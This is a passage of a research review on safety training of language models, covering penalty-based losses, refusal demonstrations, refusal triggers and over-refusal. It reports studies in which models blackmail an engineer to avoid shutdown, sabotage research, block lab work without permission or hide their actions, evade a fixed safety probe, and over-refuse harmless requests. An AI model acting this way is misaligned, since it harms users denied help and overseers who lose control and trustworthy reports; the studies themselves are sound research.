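for each bad reply $y$. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the reply's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. This weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the reply becomes rarer. If $\beta$ is very small, the weight hardly changes and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

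Mao and colleagues achieve a similar result token by token. Once the probability $p$ of a token in a bad reply is below its reference value $p_{\text{ref}}$, their loss lowers the token's logit by $p(1-p_{\text{ref}})/p_{\text{ref}}$, which shrinks linearly to zero as $p$ falls. They also train on replies labelled as good, so their method does not rely on bad outputs alone. The next table compares the losses for a single output that starts at a probability of 0.60. Each entry is the amount by which one step of size 1 lowers its logit.

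| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | Loss of Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With $\beta$ set to 0.1, a common choice in DPO, NPO's weight halves only when the reply's probability has fallen to about 1/59,000 of its original value. For a 100-token reply this happens quite early, because each token only needs to become about 10% less likely.

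Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, earlier methods had difficulty making the model forget even 10% of the authors, while NPO-based methods gave reasonable results for 50% or more. The best results came from combining NPO with supervised training on the biographies the model was supposed to remember.

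That retained data supplies the good behaviour, because NPO's loss has no term for any reply except the bad one. The loss uses the reference model only to measure how far the bad reply's probability has fallen. For a single bad output with separate logits, NPO moves the probabilities along the same path as gradient ascent but slows down as it goes. It limits the damage to the rest of the model but does not make the supportive reply any more likely to replace the harmful one.

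### Answers that the model writes itself

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, discard the preferred replies in human preference data for a different reason. In the datasets they examined, the preferred reply was often barely less harmful than the rejected one, so training on it could reinforce harm. They keep only the rejected replies and contrast each with several answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ that the model has generated. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), minimises

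$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right)$$

in the form they used for their experiments, with one reference model. The first term raises the average log-probability of the model's own answers, and the second lowers that of the harmful one. As in DPO, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. Averaging over many answers also means that one harmful answer among them does less damage than it would in a single DPO pair.

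The researchers took about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one human-labelled harmful reply, and generated 11 answers per prompt. They used D2O to train Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, and scored its replies with a reward model for harmfulness, where lower is safer. D2O lowered the score from 1.36 to −4.27. Ordinary DPO reached −1.02 on the same number of human-labelled pairs and −3.16 on the full dataset, which had 23 times as many human labels. GPT-4 preferred the D2O model's replies to Alpaca's in 62% of comparisons, against 40% for DPO on the full dataset. D2O did not affect general knowledge, but the helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.17.

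These gains depend heavily on how the model produced its own answers. The researchers had prompted it with a variety of instructions, including moral ones, which made the answers safer and more diverse. When they removed the instructions, the harmfulness score was 1.09, hardly better than untrained Alpaca. Removing the self-generated answers entirely, which leaves the NPO loss, gave a score of −0.91, so the model was less harmful when trained with no answers of its own than with ones generated without the instructions.

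D2O therefore needs only negative labels from humans, but it does not train on bad replies alone. Each update compares a bad reply with answers that the developer has reason to think are better, and the instructions given to the model describe a better answer. These answers do not need to come from the model as it trains, since refreshing them during training improved the score only from −4.21 to −4.27.

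Duan and colleagues also conclude that human negative labels matter more than positive ones. Their main evidence is that DPO with human-labelled harmful replies and the self-generated answers beat DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-3.5. But the two datasets also differed in their preferred replies, and one had six times as many responses as the other. In a separate test on the small model Phi-3-mini, using GPT-4o to select higher-quality answers as positive examples raised the helpfulness score from −2.16 to 0.78 but barely changed the harmfulness score.

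Alternate preference optimisation, an unlearning method from 2024, was developed in response to the nonsensical outputs of negative-only training. The developer asks the model to write a plausible alternative to each answer it should forget. DPO then trains the model to favour the alternative over the original, while an added loss on retained data preserves the model's other knowledge. The model continues to write readable, relevant text because training includes an example of such text for every penalised answer.

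However, the alternative may be fluent but false. This is harmless when the question is about an author who never existed. Yao and colleagues, who prefer no answer to a wrong one, object to such results in an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, after which it could describe him as an actor or writer. For the painkiller request, a plausible alternative number of tablets could be as dangerous as the right one, so the developer would have to ask for a different kind of reply.

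### A KL term in place of good examples

A KL term can also supply the replacement directly. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, a study from Google DeepMind, begin with the distribution they want: the reference model's outputs with the bad ones removed. Fitting the model to that distribution by maximum likelihood is equivalent to maximising

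$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \text{ bad}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

with $\beta = 1/Z$, where $Z$ is the share of the reference model's outputs that are bad. The order inside the KL term matters. It averages over replies from the reference model, so it charges heavily for losing any reply that the reference model often gives. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's replies instead.

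In the painkiller example, $Z$ is 0.60, so the derivation gives a $\beta$ of about 1.67. At that value the harmful reply disappears and the others keep their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.75 for the refusal, 0.20 for the supportive reply and 0.05 for nonsense. With a $\beta$ of 2, the harmful reply would have a probability of 0.20. Below 1.67, the penalty outweighs the KL term and the objective again has no limit. The correct $\beta$ depends on how often the model gives a harmful reply to each prompt, but the researchers tune a single value for all prompts.

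They tested the method on the language model Gemma 2B, using 500,000 prompts from real conversations. A reward model ranked four replies to each prompt, and the negative-only version penalised the lower two. Because half of the outputs counted as bad, the formula gives a $\beta$ of 2, which is the value they used. Gemma's reward rose under these penalties alone, but more slowly than when it also learned from the two higher-ranked replies. Training became unstable when $\beta$ was too small.

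This was a test of general chat quality, in which training penalised the worse half of the model's current replies. Unlike a list of harmful texts, these relative labels remain informative as the model improves, because some replies always rank lower than others.

The same study shows how much a penalty can add when the data already contains good behaviour. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack objects from a mixture of good and bad attempts. Imitating all of them gave a reward of 24, and imitating only those labelled as good gave only 27 because there were few of them. Imitating everything while penalising the bad attempts gave 77, and adding extra weight on the good ones raised this to 93. The researchers had built the dataset to make the effect large. The robot learned the good behaviour from the recorded attempts, and the penalty kept it from copying the bad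 parts of them.

The method requires an accurate calculation of the KL term. With a language model, the developer can do this at each token because the model's full probability distribution is available. When the full distribution is unavailable, the developer needs many samples from the reference model.

### Finding the rare bad output

Reinforcement learning penalises only outputs that the model produces during training. The Gemma run sampled about two million replies. A harmful reply that appeared once in a million would have come up about twice in that run, but about a thousand times in a service that answers a billion requests.

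Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to look for such replies. It learns to approximate the distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$$

which favours replies that have a low reward $r$ but are still fairly likely under the model in training. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the low reward. The method, RePULSe, then applies gradient ascent to the replies it finds. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside it and maintains the average quality of the model's replies.

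In a toy experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 completed the words "This man is a" with two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a set of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly but then made little progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues trained two larger models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary prompts and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very low-scoring replies, even though the main model received half as many updates because half the sampling budget went to RePULSe's second model. RePULSe also appeared to resist an automated attack better, although that test covered only ten prompts.

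The advantage depended on training nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, RePULSe performed much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning that had trained for twice as long. The approach also risks Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect because it deliberately penalises unlikely outputs, so the reward and KL terms have to counteract that effect. It also leaves the developer with a second model that specialises in harmful output, which could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

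### What a model can learn from penalised text

A model may have to memorise a particular text to assign it a low probability. Roger (2023), in the Redwood Research study *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model can later reproduce what it learned this way. The worry was that a developer who penalised an AI system for exploiting a software bug might teach it the bug.

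The experiment used random passwords, each made of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26. Roger first trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, to produce random passwords after the word "regular". He then used DPO to penalise 2,560 specific passwords after the same word, with fresh random passwords as the preferred outputs. During this stage he froze the second half of the network so that the model would store what it learned in the first half, where it could use it in other contexts. Finally, he trained the model to produce 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the DPO penalties. The model was never trained to produce the remaining 5%.

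Those held-out passwords nevertheless became more likely after "reverse". At the best point in the final stage, the average probability of their tokens was 13% above chance, and the increase was statistically significant across eight runs. Chance is 1 in 26, or 3.8% per token, so the probability rose only to about 4.3%, which is too low for anyone to recover a 16-token password.

The effect disappeared without the two prefixes or without freezing, and it appeared only in some Pythia models and only when fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out. The last stage rewarded the model directly for recalling other penalised passwords. The experiment shows that information can pass from penalised examples into later outputs, but not that this happens in ordinary safety training.

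Roger distinguishes the effect from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because jailbreaks mostly recover material the model could already produce before that training. The risk is therefore greatest when a penalised example contains something new to the model, such as a leaked password or an unpublished security flaw. It is lower for information such as a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, which is probably in the pretraining data already.

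## Training on examples of good answers

In many safety datasets, the demonstrated answer is a refusal. A model trained on hundreds of refusals can start to refuse any prompt that resembles those refused in the training examples, so demonstrations can teach the same avoidance as penalties.

### Who writes the answers and what the loss rewards

The developer collects harmful prompts and pairs each with a safe answer, which now usually comes from another language model or from an earlier version of the same one working under special instructions. The developer mixes these pairs with a larger number of ordinary requests and helpful answers, and fine-tunes on both. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined loss as

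$$\alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} -\log \pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{ordinary } x} -\log \pi(y_{\text{answer}} \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the safety examples receive. The second sum matters a great deal. With $\alpha = 1$ the model never sees a prompt that it should answer, and in their tests such a model refused every one of a set of harmless requests.

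The loss rewards the model for predicting the exact words of the demonstration. If every safety example begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model soon predicts each word after the first with near certainty, and those words then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Most of the learning happens at the first token, which the model must predict from the prompt alone and can get right just by classifying the prompt as one to refuse or one to answer. If the opening words instead vary with the request, the model has to use more of the prompt to predict them.

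### Three kinds of target

For the painkiller request, a *bare refusal* would be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It teaches the model only which prompts to turn away. An *explained refusal with redirection* might be "I won't give you a number, because an overdose could kill you. A crisis line can talk with you right now." The model could learn from the explanation what makes the request dangerous, and the crisis line gives the user somewhere else to turn. A *full safe answer*, or safe completion, addresses the person's situation as far as safety allows, like the supportive reply that asks whether the user has taken anything.

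Full safe answers are the hardest to write. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give an example from their training data in *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from Anthropic. A security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval, now that attackers move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to pick a percentage because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. A bare refusal would also withhold the number but offer nothing else, whereas the assistant suggests automatic action for small reversible steps, human approval for large ones, and ways to speed up the approval.

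Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part of a refusal contributes. They split the answers in 256 safety examples into the refusal statement and the explanation, then fine-tuned pretrained models on different arrangements of the two, always with the same 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after fine-tuning with harmful requests from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct benchmarks, and with harmless but harmful-sounding requests from XSTest and OKTest.

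| Safety answers in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Refusal, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Explanation, then refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation only, naming the harmful act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

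Adding an explanation after the refusal did not help, and the model did slightly worse on the harmless requests than with the refusal alone. Removing the refusal and training only on the explanation helped a lot. The model trained on refusals with explanations answered a question about how to blow up a balloon with an apology and a statement that it could not provide information about anything harmful, while the model trained only on explanations gave instructions. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B.

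Training on explanations alone slightly raised harmful compliance, which reached 8% for Mistral on MaliciousInstruct, compared with 0% for the usual refusal followed by an explanation. On four benchmarks of adversarial prompts, however, explanations alone worked about as well as refusals with explanations. Kim and Kim did not test full safe answers. Their explanation-only replies to harmful requests tend to be short lectures about danger and the law, which are not enough for a suicidal user.

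### Refusal triggers

A model can learn to refuse based on the wrong part of a prompt. Suppose whether it refuses depends on one logit, $b + w_h h + w_c c$, where $h$ is 1 if the user is in danger and $c$ is 1 if the prompt mentions a dose of painkillers. In the training data, every safety example has $h = c = 1$ and every ordinary example has $h = c = 0$. The gradients for $w_h$ and $w_c$ are then identical at every step, so if the two weights start equal, they stay equal. If training ends with $b = -4$ and both weights at 4, the model refuses a suicidal user who asks about a dose 98% of the time and someone who wants a recipe 2% of the time. It refuses half the time when a nurse asks about a dose ($h = 0$, $c = 1$).

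Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that a model learns to associate with refusal. One of their harmful training prompts is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Fine-tuning a model to refuse this prompt can teach it to associate refusal with creating a video, endorsing a product, or even the words "Can you help me".

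To find the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt so that only the harmless content remained. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. An uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B refused 4% of these rewrites before safety training and 71% afterwards, even with 80% of the weight on ordinary examples. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites until they had little in common with the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45%. In a separate test, the harmless questions that Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

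Their remedy is to use the triggers as prompts and train the model on helpful answers to them. In the calculation above, training on answers to a few nurses' questions would lower $w_c$, and $w_h$ would have to rise for the model to keep refusing the suicidal user. In the experiment, 248 matched examples reduced refusals of harmless requests far more than about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The uncensored Llama model refused 96% of school mathematics problems when trained with Alpaca and 1% when trained with the matched examples. On a set of harmless requests that closely mirror harmful ones, refusals fell from 96% to 56%.

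That is still a lot of refusals, since the same model had refused only 10% of those requests before any safety training. The remedy also made the model somewhat less safe. Harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench succeeded 8% of the time with the remedy and 1% without it, compared with 86% before any safety training. A model that refuses nearly every mathematics problem is much worse than anything a developer would release, so the improvement was probably large partly because the training recipe was harsh. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is little evidence of whether a reply was useful.

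### Whether refusals in the data cause over-refusal

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) found in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* that leaving out demonstrations of refusal did not prevent over-refusal. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts. One version paired each harmful prompt with a safe answer, typically a refusal. Two others paired it with a harmful answer and used a loss that penalised that answer. One of these losses was unlikelihood applied to the whole reply. The other also penalised tokens similar in meaning to those in the harmful answer.

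Lu and colleagues repeatedly measured safety and over-refusal on XSTest during training. Over-refusal was low at first and rose as the models became safer, following the same curve for all three methods. At the same level of safety, a model that had never seen a refusal in its fine-tuning data declined harmless requests about as often as one trained on refusals. Lu and colleagues conclude that safe answers to toxic instructions are not the reason for over-refusal.

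This fits the refusal-trigger account better than it first appears to, because all three methods used the same harmful prompts and the same ordinary ones. In the calculation above, the danger and the mention of painkillers always occur together, so the two weights would stay equal whether training demonstrated a refusal or penalised the harmful reply. Xue and colleagues also found over-refusal under reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward in place of the demonstrated refusals. With Alpaca as the ordinary data, the model's refusal rate on harmless lookalike requests rose from 10% to 67%, while with matched examples it was 18%. Both papers provide evidence that a model can over-refuse without copying refusals from its data.

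They disagree on whether the data can shift the trade-off. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training method makes little difference to it, but they compared penalties with only one style of safe answer. Kim and Kim found that when they varied the style and held the prompts fixed, compliance with harmless requests on XSTest ranged from 39% to 80% at nearly the same level of safety. So over-refusal can occur without refusals in the data, but a stock refusal at the start of each answer can make it considerably worse.

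Lu and colleagues also added 3,335 harmless prompts containing the same toxic words as the harmful ones, with helpful answers from another model. A similar approach worked for Xue and colleagues, but here the model became less safe, and when the researchers strengthened the penalty to compensate, it began to answer in languages other than English. They blame the use of AI-generated data, but Xue and colleagues used it too. A more likely explanation is that the new examples demonstrated complying with prompts full of toxic words, while the penalty gave no example of what to write instead when the request really was harmful. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that matched harmless examples work best alongside demonstrations for the harmful prompts.

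### Stock refusals and natural answers

Most deployed assistants are fine-tuned further, often by a customer for a particular job, and this can weaken their safety training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are lost quickly because the model learns them as a fixed string. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information".

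Researchers compared how strongly different target responses push a model to change by computing the gradient at its output layer for the same four harmful prompts. A fixed refusal gave a gradient of size 58.6, and an arbitrary fixed sentence gave 54.4. A natural answer written for each prompt gave only 7.3, because the model already assigned such text a fairly high probability. Fine-tuned models also learned the fixed refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence equally fast, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 steps.

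To get natural answers for another model's safety training, the researchers told an instruction-tuned model to analyse how and why each request was harmful and to respond on that basis. For two of the three model families, they first had to make the instruction-tuned model less safe by weakening its refusals, partly through fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. In the Llama data, this step reduced the share of answers that began with a conventional refusal from 94% to 0.2%.

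They then trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 safety examples, and afterwards on 10,000 more ordinary examples. Each cell of the table gives the share of replies to AdvBench prompts that were harmful before and after the second stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Instruction-tuned model's usual replies | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49%, then 75% | 47%, then 64% | 29%, then 59% |
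| Mistral-7B | 24%, then 87% | 18%, then 73% | 11%, then 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42%, then 80% | 38%, then 69% | 35%, then 61% |

Natural answers gave the lowest harmful share at both stages for every model. It is less clear whether they also slow the forgetting. On Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 percentage points after natural answers and by 26 after fixed refusals, so natural answers ended lower only because they started lower. On Llama, it rose by 26 points after natural answers and by 38 after fixed refusals. When the researchers continued training the Llama models on mathematics instead, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 68% to 34% after natural answers and from 61% to 16% after fixed refusals. None of these models would be safe to deploy after the extra training.

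Natural answers did not reduce over-refusal. The model trained on them refused 9.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, against 9.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals. There was much less over-refusal to remove than in Kim and Kim's study, which could explain the apparent conflict between the results. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used nine ordinary examples for each safety example, while Kim and Kim used four, and Kim and Kim's judge also counted overcautious partial answers as refusals.

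Longer answers can also reveal more. The natural-answer model produced somewhat fewer replies with usable harmful detail than the fixed-refusal model (21% against 24%), but slightly more with highly specific detail (5.2% against 4.0%). The researchers warn that explaining why something is dangerous may reveal a hazard the user did not know about. An answer that explains exactly how a painkiller overdose causes damage would carry this risk even if it gave no number of tablets.

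### Good actions and the reasons for them

A set of demonstrations can cover only a small part of what users will ask. The best evidence on how far their effect spreads comes from two 2026 studies, but both test agentic misconduct (harmful actions by a model working with some independence) rather than harmful text. Both studies use only fictional scenarios. In a typical one, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company plans to shut it down, and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible.

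Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of very similar situations in which the assistant always behaved well, and the average fell only to 15%.

Next they generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant's actions were just as good as before, but more of each reply explained why they were right. These explanations appeared in the visible reply because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning step. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced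 it to about 1%.

The experiment only roughly compares demonstrating actions with demonstrating reasons. In a sample from the first set, the assistant already briefly gives a reason for rejecting sabotage. The added instructions also changed what the assistant cared about in its replies, such as raising concerns through proper channels. But the experiment shows that two sets of demonstrations with equally good behaviour can have very different effects.

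Both sets closely resembled the tests, so training on them could have fixed the tested behaviour without changing much else. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, as in the power-grid example. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the tests as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

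Most of that effect came from the last step of data preparation, when Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. (Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, also had a model revise its answers against written principles.) Without the rewriting, the same kind of advice data left misconduct at 19%, barely below where it started. A developer who spent the whole budget on collecting prompts would probably see similarly little improvement.

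### Teaching the principles first

Demonstrations can fit several principles at once. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a pretrained Llama 3.1-8B on different synthetic documents. One set explained preferences for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expressed such preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

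The documents discuss a model specification, a text that sets out how the model should behave and why. Li and colleagues train the model on them between pretraining and fine-tuning. They tried this method on the email-agent tests, using a specification that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The demonstrations were simple one-turn conversations with no tools or company email. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. When the models were trained on demonstrations that included written reasoning, but not on the documents first, the rates were 48% and 14% respectively.

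With the documents, models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations, depending on the model and on whether the demonstrations included reasoning. However, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct without the documents when it was trained on enough demonstrations that included reasoning. The documents may therefore matter most when good demonstrations are scarce, although with misconduct already near zero, the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

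The specification's content also mattered. When the specification had five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules as grounds for a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the original five cut it to 2%. For harmful text, the nearest parallel is Kim and Kim's finding that explanations work better when they name the harmful act. In the painkiller case, a specification could say that the danger to the user is what matters, which would give the model a reason to treat the nurse differently even if no demonstration featured a nurse.

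Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, without any demonstrations of the test scenario. They also found that documents taught the content of the constitution better than chats did. They suspect that training on chats full of facts the model doesn't know can teach it to make facts up.

Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested for new failures. In one simulation, an AI laboratory plans an experiment that the model has objected to on another model's behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team what they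 had done each time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid what it had done in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour and had refined this one partly against Opus 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. But the models that had stopped blackmailing engineers still overrode them in a situation their training had not covered.

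## Refusal and evasion as ways to avoid a penalty

At one stage of its training in 2022, Anthropic's assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive. It told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues blamed their harmlessness data, which marked replies to avoid but included very little guidance on good ones.

### The evasive assistant of 2022

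Crowdworkers talked to the models under two sets of instructions. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Each conversation continued from the reply they had picked, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and the harmlessness ones got worse. The researchers had workers pick the more harmful reply because they wanted to see how far a determined user could push the model, and because workers made mistakes when they had to provoke harm and choose the least harmful reply at the same time.

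These labels were preference pairs, not pure penalties, but the preferred reply could still be poor. It tended to get worse as a conversation went on. If a worker making the painkiller request had twice picked the reply that went further along with the plan, both replies at the third turn came from a model that was already cooperating. According to Bai and colleagues, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like after the first turn.

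A model probably only had to write "I can't answer that" to score well on harmful prompts. This requires recognising a harmful request, which is much easier than answering ordinary questions well. The researchers compared the reward model's scores for the trained assistant with its scores for the replies in the comparison data. The assistant's scores were in the upper tail of that data on harmful prompts, but well within the normal range on helpfulness prompts. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness. The data contained few comparisons in the upper tail, so the reward model had little basis for ranking a thoughtful reply above a bare refusal.

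The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. A good reply to the painkiller request would do almost exactly that. More comparisons of the same kind would not have produced such a model, because if refusing counts as the least harmful reply, no other reply can rank above it.

They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This rewards the model more often for engaging with people, but it adds no example of a negotiator's reply. By changing the balance, they could produce models that avoided almost every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. They planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

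The final assistant still avoided some questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it apologised and said that it had no criteria for deciding and that an AI assistant has no opinion on subjective matters such as beauty. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it disclaimed any personal opinion, then explained that every US state allows same-sex marriage and that 60% of Americans support it. When asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, it rejected the idea and called for treating them with respect. The user loses nothing from the disclaimer in the second reply, because the information follows it. The first reply prevents no harm, since a model could discuss how ideas of beauty differ without choosing anyone.

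### What the preferred replies contained

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), Anthropic's follow-up study, attributes more of the evasiveness to the crowdworkers' choices. They had rewarded evasive replies to harmful input, probably because their instructions covered only harm. The two explanations are compatible, since every vote against a harmful reply counted in favour of the evasive reply shown beside it.

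Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 replies that counted as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem and gave advice. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had written nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. Since the acceptable group includes plain refusals, the share of replies that explained the problem and gave advice must be lower than 11.8%. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and only once each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but acceptable replies would still be a minority after a moderate correction.

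They then trained three older models with DPO on the full dataset, including the helpfulness comparisons. They chose old models so that any safety behaviour would come from this data. A second version left out every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often the models refused prompts from XSTest.

| Model | Full data, harmless prompts | Full data, unsafe prompts | Filtered data, harmless prompts | Filtered data, unsafe prompts |
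|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 34% | 61% | 23% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16% | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26% | 63% | 21% | 59% |

Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused at most 1.4% of either kind of prompt. The harmlessness comparisons therefore produced nearly all the refusals, including those of harmless requests. Some of these refusals imitated the failed replies in the data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. One typical reply apologised for not understanding the question.

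Refusal rates also varied with the group mentioned. On harmless prompts about discrimination, GPT-2 refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness conversations, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful ones. Identity terms had probably become refusal triggers. Filtering them out reduced refusals of harmless prompts for two of the three models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts for all three.

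A related problem appeared in 2021, before chat assistants became common. Xu and colleagues and, separately, Welbl and colleagues studied language models that developers had altered to produce less toxic text. The models had become worse at predicting text about minority groups or in their dialects. This is a clear case of avoidance, and it harms people who did nothing to attract a penalty. The model becomes less likely to insult a group partly because it becomes worse at writing about the group at all, or at writing as its members do.

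The refusal rates in the table come from searching replies for stock phrases. This method counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal on principle, and it misses a reply that changes the subject without apologising. The models in the table are also far smaller and older than current assistants. The newer models that Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained refused fewer than 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but their training data and method were different too, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

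### Avoidance without refusal

Changing the subject is exactly what one model learned to do in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The method penalises patterns inside the model instead of its text. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The researchers fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign replies. With a single probe, training then minimises

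$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $h_t$ holds the activations at token $t$ of a reply with $T$ tokens, and $z$ is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text. $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the model's predictions on ordinary requests close to those of the base model. The first term reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower, whether or not the reply answers the user.

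When the probe stayed fixed, the model evaded it. Its activations crossed the probe's boundary and the loss fell to zero, but the model still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, compliance with harmful requests fell substantially.

One of their test prompts asked for a tutorial on making a bomb. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct declined in one sentence and offered to help with something else. The researchers started from an altered copy without the internal direction that produces refusals, and this copy began a step-by-step tutorial. After probe training, it explained that in cooking a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas with ingredients and cooking steps.

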